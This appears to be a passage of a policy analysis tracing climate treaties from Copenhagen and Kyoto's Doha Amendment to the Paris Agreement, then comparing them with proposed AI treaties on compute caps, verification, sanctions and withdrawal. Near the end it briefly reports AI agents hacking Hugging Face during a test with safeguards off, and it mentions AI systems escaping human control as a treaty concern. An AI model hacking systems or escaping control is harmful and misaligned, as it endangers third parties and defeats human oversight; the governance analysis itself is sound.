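Bodansky calls the Accord "a potentially significant breakthrough". For the first time, the major developing countries had agreed to list their own pledges in an international document and to let others examine the results. This began to break down the division between rich and poor countries that had shaped Kyoto and was the US Senate's main objection to it. The Accord also included a numerical limit on warming, which neither the 1992 convention nor Kyoto had contained, and offered new money. The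 countries that responded to it produced over 80 per cent of global emissions, while the 36 countries under Kyoto's caps produced 24 per cent in 2010.

Those percentages measure coverage and are a poor guide to effort. Much of the 80 per cent came from countries whose pledges allowed their emissions to keep growing, and no country faced a penalty for missing its target. Still, Kyoto's advantage was smaller than the word "binding" suggests. Its caps had not bound the United States, and Canada had openly abandoned its target by December 2009. China's voluntary pledge, on which it would report every two years, was more than it had ever agreed to under Kyoto.

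Bodansky also warned that the Accord might be the furthest climate cooperation would go for some time, since the leaders themselves could not agree on more. If some governments kept blocking consensus, the countries that supported the Accord might have to write its detailed rules on their own.

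## The second round of caps and the move to national pledges

The Copenhagen summit ended without caps for the years after 2012, and the Kyoto Protocol's members went back to negotiating them. The protocol's rules made this hard because each new set of caps needs an amendment to Annex B under Article 3.9 and written consent from each country under Article 21.7. Under a draft decision circulated during the talks (UNFCCC, 2010), governments were to note, before adopting any new caps, that every country listed in the table of caps had consented in writing.

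Under Article 20, any member can propose an amendment but must send the text to the secretariat six months before the meeting that will consider it, as the Centre for Science and Environment's *Article 13* explains. Members try for consensus and can fall back on a three-quarters vote. The amendment then takes effect 90 days after three quarters of the members have formally accepted it. The UNFCCC put the number needed at 144, not counting the European Union because its member states counted individually.

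In the end 37 countries negotiated new caps. Even if all of them had accepted the amendment at once, it could not have taken effect without 107 more acceptances from countries that had no cap and little reason to hurry. The 1997 rule for bringing the protocol into force had counted emissions as well as countries, but the amendment rule counted only countries, so a small island state had the same weight as Germany.

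Kyoto probably had to require each country's written consent to a new cap, since few governments would have joined a treaty that let others tighten their targets. But its caps expired at the end of 2012, so a country that wanted no second cap only had to decline one. If negotiators had kept the caps in force until members agreed on new ones, such a country would have had to withdraw openly, as Canada did. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes further by letting a two-thirds vote of its members tighten controls on chemicals it already covers. The vote binds all members, with no new ratifications.

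### Japan, Russia and New Zealand decline

Japan was the first country to refuse a second round of caps. At the start of the Cancún climate conference in late 2010, its delegate announced that Japan would not accept another Kyoto target under any circumstances. The government argued that the caps covered only about a quarter of world emissions and that a second round would lock in a treaty that put no caps on the United States or China. It wanted a single agreement covering all the major emitters. The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 made Japan's emissions much harder to cut, but Japan had made its decision months earlier.

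Russia similarly argued that more caps for a shrinking group of countries would do little for the climate. It also had little to lose by declining a new cap, because its existing one had never forced it to cut emissions and the market for its surplus units had collapsed.

New Zealand waited until November 2012 to decline a cap for Kyoto's second period. Its climate minister, Tim Groser, said it would instead take a voluntary target under the 1992 climate convention, alongside the countries responsible for 85 per cent of the world's emissions. Those countries had no Kyoto cap for the second period, so the remaining caps would cover about 15 per cent.

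All three objected that their competitors had no binding caps, and their refusals left the countries that did accept caps with even more competitors without them. All three still kept some kind of voluntary target.

### The Doha Amendment

Governments adopted the new caps in Doha in December 2012, less than a month before the first commitment period ended. These caps ran for eight years instead of five. The table gives each cap as a percentage of base-year emissions.

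| Country | 2008–2012 | 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 92 | 80 |
| Switzerland | 92 | 84.2 |
| Norway | 101 | 84 |
| Iceland | 110 | 80 |
| Australia | 108 | 99.5 |
| Ukraine | 100 | 76 |
| Japan | 94 | none |
| Russia | 100 | none |
| New Zealand | 100 | none |
| Canada | 94 | none (withdrew) |
| United States | 93 (never ratified) | none |

Liechtenstein, Monaco, Belarus and Kazakhstan also took caps. Together the participating countries aimed to bring their emissions 18 per cent below 1990 levels, according to IISD, and the UN climate secretariat described this as an increase from 5 per cent in the first period. Much of the increase came from the change in membership, because the average no longer included Russia's target of no cut and the European Union now made up most of the group.

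The new numbers were also closer to national pledges than to negotiated caps, as governments were using the treaty to record targets they had set at home. The European Union's 20 per cent was the unconditional offer it had brought to Copenhagen and had already written into its own law, and its emissions were nearly 20 per cent below 1990 levels when the period began. Australia's 99.5 per cent was converted from its pledge to cut emissions by 5 per cent from 2000 levels by 2020. Australia kept the option of moving to 15 or 25 per cent, but a footnote to the amendment states that this "does not amount to a new legally binding commitment".

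The amendment did fix one old fault by requiring each country to cancel any part of its new allowance that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010. Country B from the earlier examples emitted 88 Mt a year in the first period. With a cap at 95 per cent of its base-year emissions of 100 Mt, it would have received 760 Mt for eight years but could keep only 704 Mt, so it would lose most of its new hot air before it could sell any. Several of the other capped countries also declared that they would not buy surplus units carried over from the first period. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected to the package in the closing session, but the conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah, had already brought down his gavel.

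When governments removed surplus emission units from the treaty, the largest holder of those units was leaving it, so the rule mattered far less than it would have in 1997.

### In force for one day

Countries could apply the Doha Amendment provisionally, and the European Union enforced its target through its own laws, so the caps had practical effect before they became binding. According to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications* (2017), the amendment had only 80 acceptances by August 2017, more than halfway through the period it covered.

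Five countries accepted the second round of caps in the last 16 days before the deadline: Bolivia, Angola, Ghana, Jamaica and, on 2 October 2020, Nigeria. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that Nigeria's acceptance was the 144th and arrived within hours of the deadline. The caps became law 90 days later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the commitment period.

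The final accounts took almost three more years, and the treaty's enforcement branch found that only Liechtenstein had breached its cap. Most of the group again met their caps easily. By 2020 the combined emissions of the European Union and Britain were about a third below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic, while their cap required a reduction averaging 20 per cent.

Governments never negotiated a third period, but the protocol still exists. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations under climate law. It concluded that the lack of a further commitment period had not terminated Kyoto or deprived it of legal effect, and that a state's failure to meet its cap could be an internationally wrongful act. The conclusion about missed caps applies to few cases, because the countries that rejected their caps were outside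 the treaty before a breach could be established.

### From Cancún to Paris

While Kyoto's members struggled to renew their caps, the convention's members built a system around the pledges made after Copenhagen. At Cancún in December 2010 they adopted most of what they had only "taken note" of a year earlier, including the 2°C limit, the reviews of national reports and a new climate fund. Bolivia objected, but the conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the decisions adopted. She had spent the year consulting openly, and after Copenhagen few governments wanted a second failure.

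The pledges were now recorded in official UN documents but were still not binding, so Japan was able to weaken its pledge in 2013. It replaced its target of 25 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 with one of 3.8 per cent below 2005 levels, about 3 per cent above 1990. Japan had a serious reason, since it had shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Other governments criticised the change, but Japan faced no other consequence. Under Kyoto, it would have had to buy emission units or miss its cap.

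The next conference, in Durban in December 2011, broke the standoff between the two tracks. The European Union offered to take a second Kyoto cap if all the major emitters agreed to negotiate a new agreement that would include them. Governments accepted after delegates huddled on the conference floor and settled a dispute between the European Union and India over the agreement's legal status. They set a 2015 deadline for negotiating "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" that would apply to all members from 2020, including the developing countries that the Berlin Mandate had exempted in advance.

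Governments still had to decide what the commitments in the new agreement would be. The United States and China both preferred that each country set its own target, and in 2013 governments invited each other to prepare "intended nationally determined contributions" before the final conference. More than 180 countries had submitted one by the time leaders met in Paris in December 2015, so negotiators there did not have to bargain over each country's number, as they had on the last night at Kyoto.

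The Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after governments adopted it. It first needed 55 members that together produced 55 per cent of the world's emissions. This test was similar to Kyoto's, but it counted the emissions of every country, including China and India. Joining also committed a government to little that it had not already chosen to do.

### What became binding

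The agreement combines binding duties about procedure with targets that are not binding.

| Subject | What members must do | What remains up to them |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Submit a new one every five years | Its size, its base year and most of its form |
| Action at home | Take measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge | Whether the measures are enough to achieve it |
| Reporting | Report emissions and progress, and undergo expert review | – |
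| Leadership by rich countries | – | Whether to adopt targets that cover their whole economy |

The 1992 convention also used the phrase "with the aim of", which Estrada had rejected at Kyoto as too weak.

The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. American lawyers noticed that this new binding duty could require a Senate vote, and the organisers changed the word to "should" before the text was adopted, describing the original as a drafting error. The weaker wording let President Obama join without asking the Senate. He relied on the Senate's approval of the 1992 convention, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

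A committee oversees compliance, but under Article 15 it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It has no penalty equivalent to Kyoto's 30 per cent deduction or suspension from trading.

In a 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted these duties more strictly than many governments had. It concluded that each pledge must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and go further than the last one, and that the government must make a serious effort to meet it. A country can be in breach for failing to make that effort, but not merely for missing its pledge. The opinion is not binding, although national courts can draw on it.

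The Paris Agreement also removed the need to renew commitments by amendment. Pledges sit in a public register outside the treaty text, so a government can replace its own without waiting for 144 others to accept the change.

### The American exits

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Article 28 did not allow a member to give notice until three years after the agreement had taken effect for it, and withdrawal took another year after that. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost re-election, and President Joe Biden brought it back 15 weeks later, on 19 February 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle.

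Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his government gave notice of withdrawal again a week later. The three-year waiting period had long passed, so the exit took effect a year later, on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025).

His government had already gone further on 7 January 2026, when a White House memorandum ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the 1992 convention, which no country had ever left. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg reported in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (2026) that the administration had also skipped the annual emissions inventory the convention requires. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the institutions on the list irrelevant to American interests or in conflict with them. According to the United Nations' depositary notice, *United States of America* (2026), the United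 States submitted its formal withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, with effect on 27 February 2027. In November 2026 it was therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

Leaving the convention is harder to reverse than leaving Paris, because only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that a future president could rejoin the convention using the Senate's consent from 1992, but no court has tested the argument. It is also unclear whether a president can leave a Senate-approved treaty without asking Congress, though Freedman and colleagues expected the Republican majority to support the move.

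### Did voluntary pledges solve the participation problem?

National pledges solved the problem of participation, at least in formal membership. Kyoto's second round of caps covered about 15 per cent of world emissions. Before the second American exit, every country except Iran, Libya and Yemen belonged to the Paris Agreement, and all the largest emitters had submitted pledges. China and India had refused binding caps for two decades, but they accepted pledges.

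Most members of the Paris Agreement did not renew their pledges on time. New targets for 2035 were due in 2025, and submitting one is among the agreement's few binding duties. Only 60 of 193 members had submitted or even announced a target by the deadline of 30 September, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. Those 60 produced about 63 per cent of world emissions, so the members without new targets were mostly smaller emitters. Many governments submitted theirs later, but Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) reports that the pledges made since the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) 2025 assessment made a negligible difference to projected warming.

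The pledges are also shallow. If governments met all of them, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 per cent below 2025 levels, according to UNEP's 2026 report. The lowest path back to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible requires a cut of 45 per cent (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). Barrett and Downs would expect targets that countries set for themselves to be shallow.

The American exits are harder to explain by free-riding. A free-riding country has reason to pledge little and stay in, since membership requires almost nothing and leaving avoids no penalty. The United States left the Paris Agreement, returned and left again as presidents changed, even though the agreement let it choose its own target and miss it. This pattern fits the view that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries. Making commitments voluntary makes joining easier, but it cannot satisfy a government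 that objects to the subject of the treaty. It can also make the commitments easier to abandon, because when a president joins without the Senate, a successor can leave the same way.

No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after its first exit in 2020. Unlike Kyoto's market, the agreement did not depend on American demand for emission units. Anne Olhoff, the lead author of UNEP's 2026 report, estimated that the change in American policy would add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 Mt in 2025, more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and power companies burned more coal.

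The exit also distorted one measure of progress, UNEP's estimate of the gap between what governments have pledged and what their current policies would achieve. In 2026 the gap appeared to have narrowed, which Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) attributes largely to UNEP replacing the American pledge in its calculations with projections based on American policies.

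### The case for Paris and the case against it

Supporters can point to falling projections of warming. UNEP's estimates for this century, from its key messages for 2025 and press reports on its 2026 assessment, have moved as follows:

| UNEP report | Current policies continue | Governments meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

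UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes part of the improvement in 2025 to changes in method. The 2026 figure for pledges is worse because of the American exit and revised estimates of past emissions. UNEP still credited the agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering projections and spreading renewable energy, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* coverage of the 2025 report.

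Emissions have also grown more slowly. They rose by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but have risen by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, reaching 58.4 Gt in 2025. Had they kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 5.4 Gt higher that year. That is an upper estimate of what Paris could have achieved, and the real figure is probably much smaller, because the earlier period included China's fastest industrial growth, the later one included a pandemic, and solar panels became cheap for reasons that go back well before 2015. The agreement may have helped by convincing investors that governments would keep supporting clean energy, but nobody has measured this well. The synthetic-control comparison with the Kigali Amendment found no effect from Paris.

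The stronger argument for Paris is that a binding treaty with the same members was not available. Governments had tried for one at Copenhagen and failed, and the binding caps they did renew covered a small and shrinking group of countries and mostly restated those countries' existing plans. Paris at least requires every member to publish a target that others can examine. The United States could not escape that scrutiny by leaving. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports that the American government asked UNEP to remove its data from the 2025 report, and that UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, called this "obviously impossible".

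Critics reply that publicity has not been enough. World emissions were higher in 2025 than when governments signed the agreement, and UNEP now thinks warming will inevitably pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily. The five-year cycle was supposed to make each round of pledges stronger, but the latest round barely changed the projections. The need for consensus still limits what members can decide. The 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, had overrun its deadline by 22 November because the European Union and Panama rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to International Business Times' *COP31 Climate Talks Are Collapsing Because Of Divisions Over Fossil Fuels* (2026).

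The evidence favours Paris over a second Kyoto, mostly because Paris kept large developing countries in a common system of targets and reports. There is much less evidence that voluntary pledges lead to deep cuts. China's and India's participation was an improvement on Kyoto, but both joined on terms that allowed their emissions to keep rising.

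## How proposed AI treaties deal with states that refuse

The Paris Agreement drew in almost every government by letting each choose its own target. Most proposals for a binding treaty on frontier AI instead set a common numerical limit, usually a compute cap (an upper limit on the computing power used to train or run an AI system). Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the main drafts. These drafts contain much more thorough provisions for refusal by weaker countries than by the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

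### What the proposals cap, and at what number

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Treaty proposals count the many calculations this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), and models trained with more of them tend to be more capable. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Computing power is easier to police because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

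*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found very different thresholds. The table includes the compute cap that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, the position of the campaign group PauseAI, and two thresholds that governments have adopted.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Source | What happens above it |
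|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Global cap, reviewed at least once a year |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training |
| 10²³ | Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | Safety tests decide whether development may continue |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law treats the model as posing "systemic risk" |
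| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge | Ban, including for the joint laboratory |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 | The developer had to report to the government |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would have prohibited it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

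A fixed cap also loosens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 81 times as many today. Miotti and Wasil propose a yearly meeting in Geneva to review the cap. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a new technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. They would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, though they admit that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea.

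Scholefield and colleagues give no number for the threshold in their conditional treaty. Government AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities, would set and revise it. Developers could train models above the threshold as long as the institutes judged the risk acceptable. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused.

### Who has to join

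Scher and colleagues build their agreement around the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two governments would form the agreement's Executive Council, which could add members later. The council would decide by consensus, so either government could block a decision. The council could also amend the treaty for all members, including those without a council seat. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need inspectors from both countries to be present at the site and approve the run in writing.

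The closely related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but spreads power more widely. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats on a council of fifteen, and all members would elect the other ten. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so no single government could veto them, but any member could block an amendment.

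Kyoto's negotiators had to decide how many countries, with what share of emissions, must join before the treaty took effect. Neither AI text has an article on entry into force, so both leave that question open, although the two-member council could not work without both governments. Scholefield and colleagues also set no minimum, but they write that their treaty would need the United States and China to be effective.

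Scher and colleagues expect most other governments to follow once the United States and China have joined. They concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and an American government could easily see that as a reason to refuse.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Taiwan is not a member, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections.

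José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend starting with a looser agreement, a framework convention like the 1992 climate convention. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols at the outset and set a timetable for negotiating them, to reduce the risk that the convention stays too broad.

### How members would check each other

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on finding and counting AI chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to move every large cluster of these chips into declared facilities and register it with a new international agency. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

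The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A group that stayed below the chip limit could therefore break the training limit only very slowly, unless it secretly linked several clusters.

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. They could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to confirm that it matched the declaration. If the agency suspected a hidden site, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum.

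In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council also approves these inspections. Since it acts only by consensus, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's own intelligence gathering, including satellites, and by requiring the new technical body to support that work.

The conditional treaty depends more on testing models, though Scholefield and colleagues would also require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use. The most revealing tests need access to a model's inner workings, and researchers they cite expect that institutes may get such access only to models developed in their own country. An American institute would then judge American models, and the American government would have to order any pause. The tests are also immature,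 and the British institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe.

### What happens to a country that stays out

Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that had not joined. Members would need authorisation to sell those countries other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues also propose inducements for joining, such as security guarantees and access to shared AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

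Both drafts would also let members impose sanctions, restrict assets and ban visas if there were credible evidence that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government that took such action would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory.

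The legal and practical basis for Protective Actions is weaker than the proposal's detail suggests. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about whether it allows a strike before any attack. Members would promise not to treat Protective Actions as provocation, but the country under attack might not be a member, in which case it would not have made that promise.

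Their precedents, such as the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, also involve states much weaker than the United States or China. Similar threats against those two nuclear powers would be far less credible. The chip ban would have the same problem if the United States stayed out, because the other countries would need Taiwan to withhold chips from American companies, and Taiwan depends on American support for its security.

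Robert Trager and others proposed a milder penalty in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries that enforced common safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, partly because a 2022 study found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. However, the treaty they propose does not include a trade penalty.

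### How a member could leave

The treaties proposed by Scher and colleagues and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have no end date and share the same exit rule. A country may leave after giving 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

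The wording comes from nuclear arms treaties, but the duty to give up equipment goes further than the precedents that Scher and colleagues found. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger safeguards, either remote switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or locks that would disable chips unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences.

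Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier treaties ended or let members go. The main examples are:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a member ended it | 2 years | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many members dispute this |
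| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States, twice |

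(The paper gives six months for the NPT, but Article X of that treaty requires three.)

None of the treaties that Finke surveyed set conditions for ending the restrictions once they had achieved their purpose. This matters for AI because most proponents of a cap want it to be temporary. The conditional treaty has no exit clause, so under the general law of treaties its members could not normally withdraw unless all of them consented, or unless the treaty's nature or the parties' intentions implied a right to withdraw.

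Finke assumes a cap on training compute, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, signed by China and all the NATO states. These include the United States, so the paper does not deal with an American refusal. Finke also assumes that members cannot shut down each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Some countries with weaker but real AI capabilities stay outside, and Finke's main concern is that one of them might catch up while members hold themselves back.

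The recommended agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Lifting the cap after a fixed term alone would be simple to verify, but companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the last years preparing to expand. An absence of accidents would not be a safe test either, because someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause accidents, and a safe record under a cap is weak evidence that AI would be safe without one.

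Members could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. A country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to train a model at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed a frontier facility in about four. With a four-month notice period, members who gave notice at once could be free of the cap by the time the outsider's facility was ready. With a one-year period, they could remain bound for another eight months. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

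The calculation works only if the cap is high. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, about 100 H100 chips running at full speed could reach it in four months, so an outsider would not need to build a large facility. The calculation also assumes that members notice the construction when it begins.

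Scher and colleagues want a long notice period for withdrawal so that the remaining members can dismantle a departing state's capacity before it leaves. Finke wants a short one so that members can respond to an outsider, and would not recommend an exit clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

### Binding rules that governments have accepted

The binding rules on AI that governments have adopted are much looser than the draft treaties. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the strongest example. It puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a special category but does not cap training, and the EU's AI Office can revise the threshold.

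The Act also bars AI systems that break its rules from the EU market, so it affects foreign companies whose governments have accepted no treaty. Scholefield and colleagues compare this to Trager's trade penalty and think a similar agreement between the United States and China could strongly encourage others to join. But the EU alone cannot stop an American company from training a model for customers elsewhere.

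In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members beyond the EU, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty is a framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not cap compute. That year, UN members also agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create an independent scientific panel on AI. Researchers who advised on the panel's design wanted it to report on benefits as well as risks so that more governments would take part.

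President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required US developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have regulated models above the same threshold. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

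Some of the companies that a cap would restrict have been more willing to slow down. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace of development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. They risk little by supporting a slowdown while no such agreement exists, but their support weakens the argument that a cap would have to overcome united opposition from the industry. Finke wants companies to turn their existing safety conditions for releasing a model into conditions that a treaty could use for raising its cap.

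Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would start negotiating a cap only in the third stage, when each country would also set up and test ways of checking how the other used its chips. The first step has a small precedent in the two governments' 2024 agreement to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons.

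## Kyoto's clauses applied to limits on AI

The draft AI treaties take much of their wording from arms control. Several writers have drawn on the climate talks instead, mostly in short articles that compare the two subjects broadly and don't discuss Kyoto's individual clauses.

### Published comparisons

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that Kyoto's strict, jointly negotiated targets probably discouraged the United States from taking part, and that the Paris Agreement attracted more members by letting each government set its own. It does not treat Paris as a success, because governments can promise too little when they expect no consequences, and they may hesitate to punish others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It also reports that most experts who compare AI with climate change recommend a scientific body like the Intergovernmental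 Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, instead of a treaty.

*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) argues that governments should start work on binding agreements now, so that a text is ready when severe AI risks become concrete. Perlo notes that the first climate conference called existing commitments inadequate in 1995, years before there was a strong scientific consensus. He blames Kyoto's failure largely on negotiators who misjudged whether the United States would ratify, which fits the record. But he also writes that many countries missed their targets by 2012, when all 36 countries that still had caps complied. The mistake matters for the design of an AI treaty because it suggests that members cheated, whereas Kyoto's main problem was that the countries facing the hardest cuts were outside it.

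Others conclude that a treaty should make leaving expensive, and point to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on non-members.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) applies Kyoto's tradable allowances to AI. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-risk training runs and auction permits to developers. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A run of 100 units would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5, so work on safety would save a developer money. Christoph acknowledges that regulators might issue too many permits, as happened at first in the EU's carbon market, and that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold for needing permits.

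A more basic problem is that training runs do not add up the way emissions do. A thousand small runs produce a thousand small models, while one run using the same total compute could produce a much more dangerous model. A permit market would let a rich developer buy enough permits for that run, so the scheme would still need a ceiling on each run. It would also need a regulator with authority over the largest developers, so it would not help if their government refused to take part.

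*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a longtime climate campaigner, warns against assuming that China will always be an obstacle or that a disaster will force governments to act. China refused binding targets for years, but it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. Hurricane Sandy did not force governments to act in 2012, and the essay argues that the reaction was similar in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the initial shock, people argued that it had only been a test with the safeguards switched off, and news coverage turned to other things.

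Most of these writers also say where the comparison fails. Perlo finds no climate equivalent for the concentration of advanced computing in a few countries, or for the security rivalry between the United States and China. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and power, and found that working out why a successful policy would not transfer is a lesson in itself. Comparing limits on AI with Kyoto's clauses can likewise be useful even where the comparison fails.

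### A 55 per cent rule for computing power

Kyoto could take effect only when ratifying states accounted for 55 per cent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. The nearest equivalent for AI is a share of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent.

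More recent figures are similar. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* reports a forecast by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who put the American share in 2025 at only half. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes 2031 shares for China, Europe and the rest of the world that leave the United States with about 69 per cent.

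| Estimate | United States (%) | China (%) | All countries except the United States (%) | All countries except China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, March 2025 | 75 | 15 | 25 | 85 |
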